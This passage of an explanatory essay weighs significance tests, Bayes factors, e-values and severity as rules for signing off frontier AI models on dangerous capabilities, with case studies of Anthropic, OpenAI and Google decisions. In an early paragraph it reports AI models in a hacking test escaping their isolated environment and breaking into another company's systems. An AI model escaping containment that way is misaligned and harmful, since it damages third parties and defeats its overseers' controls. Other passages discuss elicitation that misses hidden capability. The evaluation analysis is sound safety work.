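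The saving depends on assuming that the steps of a real attack are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. With ten tries at each step, a model that succeeds 10% of the time per try would complete the attack 28% of the time. The developer has to defend such assumptions separately, and the template's advantage is that critics can see them. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study the general problem of when results on some tasks can support a guarantee for a whole family of them.

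The template has no rule for how much each piece of evidence should count. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people combined different kinds of evidence about software informally and often unconvincingly. They thought that properly combining a good development record with a long clean test, using Bayesian methods, would justify more confidence than the test alone, but not dramatically more. A committee could use conservative Bayesian inference by first agreeing how far the other evidence supports a success rate of zero. In the table above, 90% support reduces the requirement to 75 clean attempts, while 10% support raises it to 512.

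The template also doesn't set the danger thresholds. The AI Security Institute presents it as a proof of concept that works for models with low enough capabilities, and expects developers of stronger models to rely on safeguards as well. Some models are clearly too good at hacking for a developer to claim plausibly that they lack the ability. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

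## Choosing a sign-off rule when the errors are unequal

How sure a committee has to be before it signs off depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the committee can't get that threshold from any of these methods.

### The expected-loss rule

Let L_hold be the cost of withholding sign-off from a safe model, including delay, lost benefits and unneeded safeguards. Let L_release be the cost of signing off a dangerous one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If P is the probability that the model is dangerous, signing off costs P × L_release on average and withholding costs (1 − P) × L_hold. Signing off is the cheaper choice when

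P < L_hold / (L_hold + L_release)

If releasing a dangerous model is as bad as withholding a safe one, sign-off requires the posterior probability of danger to be below one half. If releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is 1/1,001, so the posterior probability of safety must exceed about 0.999.

The posterior of 0.91 for the model that scored 25,342 out of 100,000 is far too low to justify signing off. The expected loss is 93 times L_hold for signing off and 0.91 times L_hold for withholding. A tester who began 90% sure and ended at 0.99 would also have to withhold. The committee doesn't need to know the exact ratio of losses, because signing off is justified only if the posterior odds for safety exceed that ratio. At odds of 9.7 to 1, any ratio above 9.7 means withholding.

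Kaur derives the same rule for red-team tests and uses it to calculate sample sizes. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Suppose also that an acceptable model produces harmful output half as often as a dangerous one. The regulator then needs 915 clean prompts if the dangerous model's harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 would increase these numbers only by half, because each clean prompt multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable. The required sample size therefore depends much more on the assumed harm rate than on the loss ratio.

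### When "dangerous" includes trivial capability

The 0.91 was the posterior probability of "exactly 25%". The remaining 0.09 covers every model with even slight knowledge, and the calculation above assigns the full L_release to each of them.

This leads to absurd decisions. A model that scored exactly 25,000 would not be signed off, because the odds in favour of guessing would be 437 to 1, short of the required 1,000 to 1. To be signed off, a model would have to score about 1.4 standard errors *below* the guessing average. A model that was guessing would score that low only about 9% of the time, so the rule would hold back about 91% of models with no capability.

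The remedy is to let the loss depend on how capable the model is. Suppose experts set the danger level at a score of 40%, which means knowing 20% of the answers and guessing the rest. Releasing a model below that level incurs no loss, and releasing one above it incurs a loss of L_release. The observed score is more than 90 standard errors below 40%. If the test is valid, the posterior probability that the model exceeds the danger level is below 10^-2000, so the developer should sign off whatever the ratio of losses.

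A loss that jumps at 40% is crude, and a loss that rises gradually can change the decision. Suppose the loss rises in proportion to the share of answers the model knows, reaching 1,000 times L_hold at 20%. If the model isn't guessing, it knows about 0.46% of the answers, which gives a loss of 23 times L_hold. There is a 9% chance that it isn't guessing, so the average loss is 2.1 times L_hold and the developer should withhold. If the loss instead rises with the square of that share, the average is 0.06 times L_hold, and the developer should sign off. The square is more realistic if an attack needs two independent pieces of knowledge, because the chance that the model has both is the square of the chance that it has one.

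### Four rules on one result

The table applies four rules to the score of 25,342. It assumes that the test is valid, that danger starts at 40%, and that L_release is 1,000 times L_hold.

| Rule | Result | Developer would | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed significance level: withhold if the p-value against "exactly 25%" is below 0.01 | 0.006 | withhold | size of the capability, length of the test, costs |
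| Bayes factor: sign off if it favours "exactly 25%" by more than 3 | 9.7 | sign off | size of the capability, prior probability of "safe", costs |
| Posterior above the threshold: sign off if the probability of a rate over 40% is below 5% | practically 0 | sign off | costs, distance from the threshold |
| Expected loss: sign off if that probability is below 1/1,001 | practically 0 | sign off | anything missing from the priors and losses |

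The Bayes factor leads to the same decision as the last two rules here only because the score is so close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the model had scored 26%, the Bayes factor would be more than a billion to one against "exactly 25%", and the developer would withhold a model that can answer only about 1% of the questions without guessing. Under the last two rules, the developer would still sign it off.

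The cutoff of 3 is a convention. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a scale, adapted from Jeffreys, that labels a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 "moderate" evidence. The label is the same whether the decision concerns a spam filter or a virus. Robert considers the choice of such cutoffs the central difficulty in using Bayes factors for decisions.

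The assumption that the test is valid matters more than the choice among the last three rules. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would have scored like a guesser. With the original priors, the probability that the model is above 40% is then 6.7% instead of practically zero, so the developer should withhold if L_release is more than 14 times L_hold. If L_release is 1,000 times L_hold, sign-off requires the chance that a capable model would score like a guesser to be below about 1 in 700. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2,200 reference models without a miss.

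Those priors are harsh because they assign the model a 40% chance of being dangerous before the test. A committee that began 99% sure the model was guessing, with the other 1% on dangerous rates, could accept an almost 10% chance of hidden capability. Good prior evidence can therefore make up for imperfect elicitation, if the committee can defend that evidence.

### Significance levels that tighten with sample size

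A developer who wants to keep the significance test can make it stricter as the test gets longer. Datta and colleagues choose the cutoff that minimises the average probability of error, weighting false rejections by the prior probability that the null is true and misses by the prior probability that the alternative is true. At 100,000 observations their cutoff is 3.46 standard errors, so the test does not reject "safe" at the score of 25,342.

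Their calculation treats both errors as equally costly. With even prior odds, their formula for the Bayes factor can be adjusted for unequal losses:

cutoff = √[ln(πn/2) − 2 × ln(L_release / L_hold)]

With n = 100,000 observations, the cutoff falls from 3.46 to 2.71 if L_release is ten times L_hold, and to 1.66 if it is 100 times. At 1,000 times, the expression under the root is negative, so no score is good enough to justify release. The cutoff for rejecting "safe" should rise with the number of observations and fall as L_release grows relative to L_hold, so a developer who makes only the first adjustment makes release easier.

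Lyons accepts that the cutoff for the p-value should fall as data accumulate, but sees no obvious way to implement this. Robert objects that picking a level such as 0.003 because the sample is large only shows how arbitrary the number is. The formula partly addresses these problems, but it requires a prior width and a value for n. If 100,000 correlated answers carry only as much information as 4,800 independent ones, the equal-loss cutoff is 2.99 instead of 3.46.

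Jeffreys thought a fixed significance level was the stranger choice. *A Critical Evaluation of the FBST ev for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (Ly and Wagenmakers, 2021) quotes him as writing that it amounts to letting the prior probability of "no effect" depend on the number of observations, "which is absurd". He was right about sharp nulls, but a developer with a danger level can test that level directly, and so has little need for a better test of "exactly 25%".

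### E-values and early stopping

Testers also like to look at results as they come in, and stopping a fixed-length test at the first significant result makes false positives more likely. Patra and Jha simulated studies of an effect that didn't exist, checking the data 100 times in each. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for a procedure based on e-values.

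An e-value is like the payout from a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis. The bet can have any terms, as long as its average payout is at most one pound if the null is true. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022), a test at significance level α rejects the null when the e-value is at least 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the null is true, an e-value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time.

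If the tester keeps reinvesting the winnings, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the payout *ever* reaching 20 is still at most 5%, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains. The tester can therefore check after every attempt and stop at any time.

The sequential test in the previous section works this way, because its running ratio is an e-value against the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least 1% of the time. A tester could instead bet everything on the model never succeeding. The e-value would then reach 20 after 299 consecutive failures instead of 332, but a single success would reduce it to zero permanently.

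Datta and colleagues point out that a Bayes factor against a sharp null is itself an e-value, and that the two methods differ only in their cutoffs. For the score of 25,342, the e-value against "exactly 25%" is about 0.10. Rejecting at the 1% level requires an e-value of 100, which the model would have reached only by scoring about 4.5 standard errors above guessing. Using the e-value removes the conflict with the Bayesian result but makes "safe" harder to reject, so a cautious developer should bet against "dangerous" rather than against "safe".

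E-values also suit decisions with more than two options. Grünwald's example is a choice among ever larger vaccination campaigns, and the same numbers work for the release of a model. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, giving it to vetted users would do 20 units of harm, selling it to the public 100, and publishing its weights 500. The developer wants the expected harm from a dangerous model to be at most 1 unit. It might take the boldest step for which the p-value against danger, multiplied by the harm, is no more than 1. If the model is dangerous, the expected harm is then

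(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

That is well over the limit. If the developer instead takes the boldest step whose harm is no larger than the e-value, the expected harm can't exceed the average e-value, which is at most 1. This holds even if the developer chooses the options and sets their harms after seeing the result, as long as it fixed the e-value's formula beforehand. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) likewise concludes that p-values are safe for yes-or-no decisions fixed in advance, but not for these wider problems.

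*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to audits in which the tester chooses each new case in light of earlier ones, as red-teamers do. The method is still new, and Grünwald warns that many standard problems have p-values but no well-developed e-value. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* notes that a badly designed procedure can be valid and yet have no power. An e-value also can't correct for weak elicitation. If the test can't bring out a capability, a dangerous model will also produce a high e-value against danger.

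### Mayo's severity requirement

The severity measure that Spanos applies to the paradox rests on a broader requirement that the philosopher Deborah Mayo defends in *Severe Testing* (2025). She argues that data support a claim only if they fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Mayo's example is an accident at a water plant that normally discharges water at about 150°F. A temperature of 153°F would be an ecological emergency. A hundred measurements average 152°F, with a standard error of one degree. The severity is about 0.98 for the claim that the true mean is above 150°F, 0.84 for the claim that it is above 151°F, and only 0.16 for above 153°F. Mayo adds that a tester who is more worried about missing a rise can make "at least 150°F" the null hypothesis without changing the severity of any of these claims.

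On the four-option test, the claim "this model's rate is below 40%" has a severity of almost 1 if the test always brings out a capability. But Mayo applies the severity requirement to the whole procedure. If 10% of dangerous models would have scored as if they were guessing, the severity can't exceed 0.9, however many questions are added. A committee can reach that conclusion without agreeing on a prior.

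Severity alone doesn't determine what to do, though, and Mayo treats the choice of action separately. At the water plant, a manager with a flat prior would put the probability of an emergency at 16%. If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the manager should act, even though the claim of an emergency has passed no severe test.

Mayo objects to Bayes factors mainly because they don't reflect error probabilities. A Bayes factor is the same whether the tester planned the sample size or stopped when the result looked good, and whether they chose the hypothesis beforehand or found it by searching the data. It can also favour a bad hypothesis over a worse one. A single white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black", but it is hardly a test of the first claim.

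She also objects to putting a lump of prior probability on a sharp null, because doing so can make a test very likely to miss small real effects. On the four-option test, if a model's true rate were 25.342%, the Bayes factor would favour "exactly 25%" about 78% of the time.

Bayesian testers reply that error control belongs in the design of a test. Van Dongen and colleagues made this case first, and Mayo's article is partly a response to theirs. They accept that the stopping rule doesn't affect the Bayes factor, and they hold that once the data are in, results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant to the evidence. They recommend that, before collecting data, the tester choose hypotheses that make specific and clearly different predictions, and a sample large enough to make misleading evidence unlikely.

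They also criticise severity for ignoring what is normal. If the plant usually discharged water at 100°F, an average of 152°F would call for urgent action, yet the severity of the claim "above 153°F" would still be 0.16. Mayo answers that a reading more than 50 standard errors above normal would suggest a faulty instrument, and that comparing 153°F only with 100°F leaves out the values in between.

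E-values help to settle part of this dispute. If the tester fixes the prior in advance, the Bayes factor against a true sharp null has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks. So optional stopping is less of a problem than Mayo suggests when the fear is that a guessing model will be wrongly judged capable. Missing a real capability is more worrying for sign-off, and no similar guarantee covers a model with one particular small capability. The Bayes factor may favour "exactly 25%" after 100,000 questions and count decisively against it after a million, so a developer who wants to release the model can stop at 100,000.

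Mayo asks only that Bayesians report severity alongside their Bayes factors. A developer could do this by stating how often a model at the danger level would pass the whole procedure, including its stopping rule and elicitation.

### Should a rejection trigger safeguards anyway?

Suppose a test rejects "safe" but the posterior still favours it. The precautionary argument is that the developer should add safeguards anyway, because it can remove them later but can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. The p-value also doesn't depend on a prior that the developer may have chosen to suit itself.

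A posterior covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly notes that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Some company rules already favour caution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which a model keeps its lighter safeguards only if it is "sufficiently below" the capability thresholds.

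The expected-loss rule supports much of this once safeguards are a separate option. Suppose delaying a safe model costs 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one costs 1,000. Safeguards cost 0.1 units and prevent 90% of the harm. The cheapest choice then depends on the probability of danger:

- below about 1 in 9,000, release without safeguards
- between that and about 1 in 110, release with safeguards
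- above that, delay

Effective safeguards that impose little burden are therefore worth adding at a much lower probability of danger than would justify a delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds a similar advantage for a middle option in its model of cyber attack and defence. For each step from one frontier model to the next, giving defenders the new model first was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. Welfare depended more on the gap between what defenders and attackers had than on how capable the newest model was.

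False alarms also do harm. With 20 independent tests at the 1% level, 18% of models with none of the capabilities would set off at least one alarm. If one model in a hundred is dangerous and the tests catch them all, only about 5% of the models that set off an alarm are dangerous. A committee that keeps seeing alarms from harmless models may get used to overriding them, and then override one from a dangerous model.

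Long tests of a sharp null make this worse. A model that knows 1% of the answers would fail the four-option test at the 1% level almost every time with 100,000 questions, but only about 4% of the time with 1,000. If every rejection brings costly safeguards, the developer has a reason to run shorter, weaker tests. The rule would also trigger safeguards for nearly every frontier model tested at length. That may be a sensible policy, but the developer could adopt it without testing.

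The precautionary argument is right that missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm, but rejecting the hypothesis of "exactly no capability" should not by itself trigger burdensome safeguards. That result justifies a small follow-up, such as checking whether the answers the model knows concern one critical laboratory step. Burdensome safeguards are justified only if there is reason to think that the model may be near the danger level, or that the test could have missed a capability that large.

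## How developers have decided in practice

Developers have often added safeguards without concluding that a model was dangerous, and they have seldom based these decisions on a significance test or a calculated posterior. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of several such decisions that show what it used instead.

### Claude Opus 4: danger not ruled out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include automated filters to stop the model from helping with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls this a precaution, taken because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop such weapons.

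In effect, the null hypothesis was that the model was dangerous, and the data failed to reject it. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the data came from expert red-teaming, trials with human participants, and automated tests in areas such as virology. In the planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude much higher scores and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. This is evidence that Claude gave some uplift, but acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good plan.

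Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no evidence of uplift, but a pilot that small could hardly have shown any. If four people had the model and four didn't, their success on a task would differ significantly at the 5% level only if everyone with the model succeeded and everyone without it failed. In the pilot, everyone did surprisingly well.

Anthropic gives no prior, significance level or ratio of losses in its account of the decision. It does stress that a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and the filters block only a narrow class of information. Even a small probability of danger justifies such light safeguards against such severe harm, so the decision looks right. But a trial with eight people could never rule danger out, and "cannot rule out" is a poor rule for later decisions unless the developer specifies what evidence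 would be enough.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It had set benchmark scores below which the answer would clearly be no, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

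Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold with current or near-future tools. Some thought it would with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and in one automated test an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but repeated an earlier warning that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently.

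A mistake about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have mattered little under Anthropic's own rules, which required two safeguards for any model that crossed it. The first was a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had. The second was a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic prepared a report to that standard anyway, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult judgement about capability. The choice of safeguards therefore hardly depended on whether the null hypothesis, "not crossed", was true.

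### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic also used the survey in its February 2026 risk report, as the main support for the stronger claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR, which had access to the survey's questions and to summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, examines that claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

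The crucial question for employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

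Five of the 16 respondents initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which can only make the result more reassuring.

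One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as negative. The final tally was therefore 15 answers of "below 50%" and one blank.

The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because of its earlier trials with software developers.

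A larger survey would have fixed only part of this problem. With no dissent in 15 answers, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 18% of comparable staff would dissent. More answers could tighten that bound, but it would still describe staff opinion rather than what the model can do. If everyone had tried the model with the same weak scaffold, a thousand answers would contain the same error.

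METR also had doubts about the hypothesis. Ruling out full automation of research would not rule out the danger that AI could greatly accelerate it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR judged the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because its own evaluations supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research.

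These two judgements are consistent, because a posterior can be high even when the test contributes almost nothing. Suppose a reviewer starts out 95% sure that the model lacks the capability, or odds of 19 to 1. If the survey result is 1.5 times as likely when the model lacks the capability as when it has it, the survey multiplies those odds by 1.5. If a capable model would have had a 90% chance of producing a credible public report by now, the months without one multiply the odds by about ten.

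| Evidence included | Odds that the capability is absent | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 19 to 1 | 95.0% |
| Prior and survey | 28.5 to 1 | 96.6% |
| Prior and public use | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |
| All three | 285 to 1 | 99.7% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why METR could discard the survey and keep the conclusion. A developer can't justify a release with evidence from public use, because that evidence doesn't exist until after the release. So when Anthropic decided to release the model, it had only something like the evidence in the second row.

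METR recommended adding an answer option such as "below 1%", surveying more people and using neutral wording. Its review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2.

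The automated tests for CB-2 did little to support that judgement. In one, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences performed an undisclosed function, then design better ones. On both parts, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, the lower of Anthropic's two benchmarks for notable capability. In the other, it had to predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Using only its general knowledge, it beat the benchmark set by a specialised protein model.

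Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". A low score would therefore have been strong evidence of safety, while a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose every model above CB-2 would score high on such a benchmark, and so would 60% of the models below it. A committee that was 95% sure the model was below CB-2 would still be 92% sure after a high score. The Bayes factor counts against "safe" here, so this is a base-rate effect and not the paradox.

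The judgement depended mainly on experts, who rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, but the panel may have had fewer than ten members. If one suitable expert in five would give a 4, a panel of nine would include no such expert 13% of the time, and a panel of three about half the time.

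In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with a plant pathologist scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a pathologist beat one of them on every measure. This is some evidence that the model can replace expertise. But the exercise was too small to show a statistically significant difference between the groups. Even if the pathologists' teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten if all five teams were equally good.

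The tests may also not have elicited the model's full capability. On the RNA task, each attempt was limited to one million tokens, far fewer than models needed to finish UK AISI's simulated network attack. The version Anthropic used for red-teaming, with its safeguards removed, also occasionally refused or underperformed.

Anthropic's conclusion still seems likely to be right, because the model repeatedly showed weaknesses such as settling on one design whatever the prompt and reassuring users about real practical obstacles. But this evidence can't support a probability of 0.999, which a committee might need if wrongly certifying a model would be much worse than wrongly rejecting it. Anthropic also restricted the model's help with advanced biology, as it had for its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it wasn't relying on its conclusion alone.

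*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses the earlier case of Mythos 5 to argue that developers already make many decisions in this grey area. It proposes keeping the top thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to a weapon the model removes. This would be an improvement if the developer fixed the levels before testing. Otherwise, the developer could still explain away an unwelcome result.

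The Mythos 5.1 card also reports a test using simulated influence campaigns, in which a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but they would have applied equally to a low score. If a developer accepts low scores as reassuring and dismisses high ones, the test has no severity in Mayo's sense.

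### Thresholds that changed

Anthropic's rules changed during the same period. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as having a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, calls instead for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety". In it, the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

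A structured argument is a sensible response to saturated tests, and it can include evidence that no single score captures. But it also gives the developer more freedom to decide what counts as enough evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

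The thresholds themselves also changed between the February policy and the September system card:

| Threshold | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons | significantly helps threat actors obtain and use weapons that could be far more damaging than COVID-19 | replaces the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential |
| AI research | could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI dramatically accelerates progress |

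Before the February policy, the threshold for AI research had been the work of one entry-level researcher, as in the survey.

The change to the first row matters because Mythos 5 was a close case. Anthropic judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That seems close to the February threshold, although that threshold also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the September wording, a model can give significant help and still fall short because it doesn't replace an expert.

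The new wording may be justified, since experts can probably judge more easily whether a model replaces a specialist than whether it could lead to a worse disaster than COVID-19. But a significance test protects against error only if the tester fixes the hypothesis before seeing the data. When a developer redefines "dangerous" as its models approach the threshold, readers can't tell how much a finding of "not crossed" reflects the model and how much it reflects the new definition. The developer could address this by reporting the result under both wordings.

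### A threshold met on expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from an amendment to the company's S-1 share prospectus. Anthropic explained that it was relying on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on its observations of the models it already had. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had judged, though with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

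Suppose AI currently makes research 1.7 times as fast, with a standard error of 0.3. A test wouldn't reject the hypothesis that the true speedup is below 2, and with a flat prior the probability that it is above 2 is about 16%. If the company expects the speedup to rise by 0.5 with its next models, give or take another 0.3, the probability that it will then be above 2 is about 68%. This increase comes entirely from the forecast, without any change in the current model's results.

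There was also outside evidence from METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*, report its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. The threshold covers the overall pace of progress, which isn't quite what METR estimated. And if an estimate is exactly at a threshold of two, a flat prior leaves the probability of having crossed it at about one half, however precise the measurement.

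Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take a long time to build. In the February policy, Anthropic's plans for this threshold included complete logs of its AI development and ambitious research into security. A company that waited for a significant result before starting this work would finish it too late. A forecast that leads to more caution also deserves less suspicion than one that leads to less caution, because the developer gains little from biasing it.

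### OpenAI and Google

In July 2025, OpenAI made a precautionary decision similar to the one on Claude Opus 4 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The system card treats the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of "High", but it applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. The null hypothesis was again that the model had the dangerous capability. The company's 2026 statement that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra has the same form.

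The indicative thresholds in OpenAI's framework come closer to a formal test. Comparing a score with a threshold tests the below-threshold hypothesis directly, which avoids the sharp null. But the framework specifies no significance level or power, so a score just under the threshold could count the same whether it came from 50 tasks or 5,000.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Its early-warning evaluations have alert thresholds that a model is expected to cross before it reaches a critical level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google applied safeguards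 while it continued to study whether the model had reached the critical level.

An alert threshold is a simple way to allow for errors that more test runs don't remove. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a success rate of 40% on 500 independent tasks, and the alert threshold is 30%. A model at the critical level would score below 30% by chance only about three times in a million, so nearly all of the ten-point gap can cover weak elicitation and improvement before the next test. But the gap is too small if better scaffolding could add 15 points, so the developer needs evidence about such gains to decide how large the gap should be.

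Google's rule also separates two decisions that Anthropic's "not crossed" finding tends to combine. Crossing the alert threshold justifies a closer look and perhaps light safeguards, while reaching the critical level can justify heavier ones. Google must still judge how its test scores relate to real attacks.

### What the European code requires

Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to addressing these uncertainties through evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, meaning that the results should be valid for the test itself, carry over to conditions outside it, and be reproducible. The chapter gives few numbers and prescribes no significance level, minimum power or prior.

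Its signatories have to include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and doubts about how well their safeguards work. A longer test would largely leave these errors unchanged. The requirements are less specific about the size of the margin, so two companies could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

The code also allows lighter assessment of a new model that is no more capable than a reference model already judged safe. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. This is close to a one-sided equivalence test, and it does not test whether the two models are exactly equal.

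Anthropic already reasons in a similar way about some releases. It cleared Claude Sonnet 5 on automated AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. For Claude Opus 5, it reported research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, but separately considered whether the model could replace Anthropic's staff. A committee that is 95% sure Mythos 5 is below the threshold should be at least as sure about a weaker model, but only if the tests rank the models correctly on the ability that matters. Any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to every model cleared by comparison with it.

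### How often the paradox could have arisen

With a flat prior over the plausible alternatives, a result just significant at the two-sided 5% level favours a sharp null only if those alternatives span more than about 17 standard errors. The table compares some of the evidence with this threshold, using the widest range each scale allows.

| Evidence | Approximate standard error | Widest range, in standard errors |
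|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pilot with 8 people, split evenly | 35 points | 3 |
| Survey of 16 staff | 12.5 points | 8 |
| Mythos 5.1 on 1,000 virus shells, compared with chance | 1.8 points | 27 |
| Opus 4.6 on 500 coding problems, 25 attempts each, counted as independent | 0.35 points | 54 |
| The same coding test, if every attempt at a problem has the same result | 1.8 points | 11 |

(The third row assumes that half of the shells assemble correctly. Its score is the chance that the model ranks a working shell above a faulty one, which is 50% for a guesser.)

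The human studies were much too small for the paradox to occur, because a significant result in any of them would have favoured an effect even under the widest possible prior.

Counterexamples are most likely to be found in the large automated suites. Anthropic's tests of automated research included a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test made up of real software problems. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on the full set, compared with 80.9% for its predecessor. Suppose a later model scored 81.7%. If all 12,500 attempts were independent and the 80.9% baseline were exact, the new score would be about 2.3 standard errors higher, and a significance test would reject "no improvement". With alternatives spread evenly from the baseline up to 100%, the Bayes factor would still favour "no improvement" by about 1.5 to 1. But if attempts at the same problem always had the same result, the difference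 would be less than half a standard error, and the significance test wouldn't reject "no improvement" either.

Even with independent attempts, the conflict arises only if someone believes that two different models have exactly the same success rate, and nobody has much reason to believe that. The virus-shell test was also precise enough, but Anthropic compared the model's score with a protein model's and had no reason to assign substantial prior probability to an exact tie. The sign-off thresholds are also limits on capability, not single values. So none of these determinations is a clear case of the paradox, and Ferrara's test of introspection remains a better example.

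The paradox could become more common if developers automate more of their testing and keep "no change from the last model" as the null hypothesis. A suite with a million varied tasks would detect differences too small to affect any safeguard. An equivalence test would avoid the problem, but the developer would still have to check whether the old model was safe.
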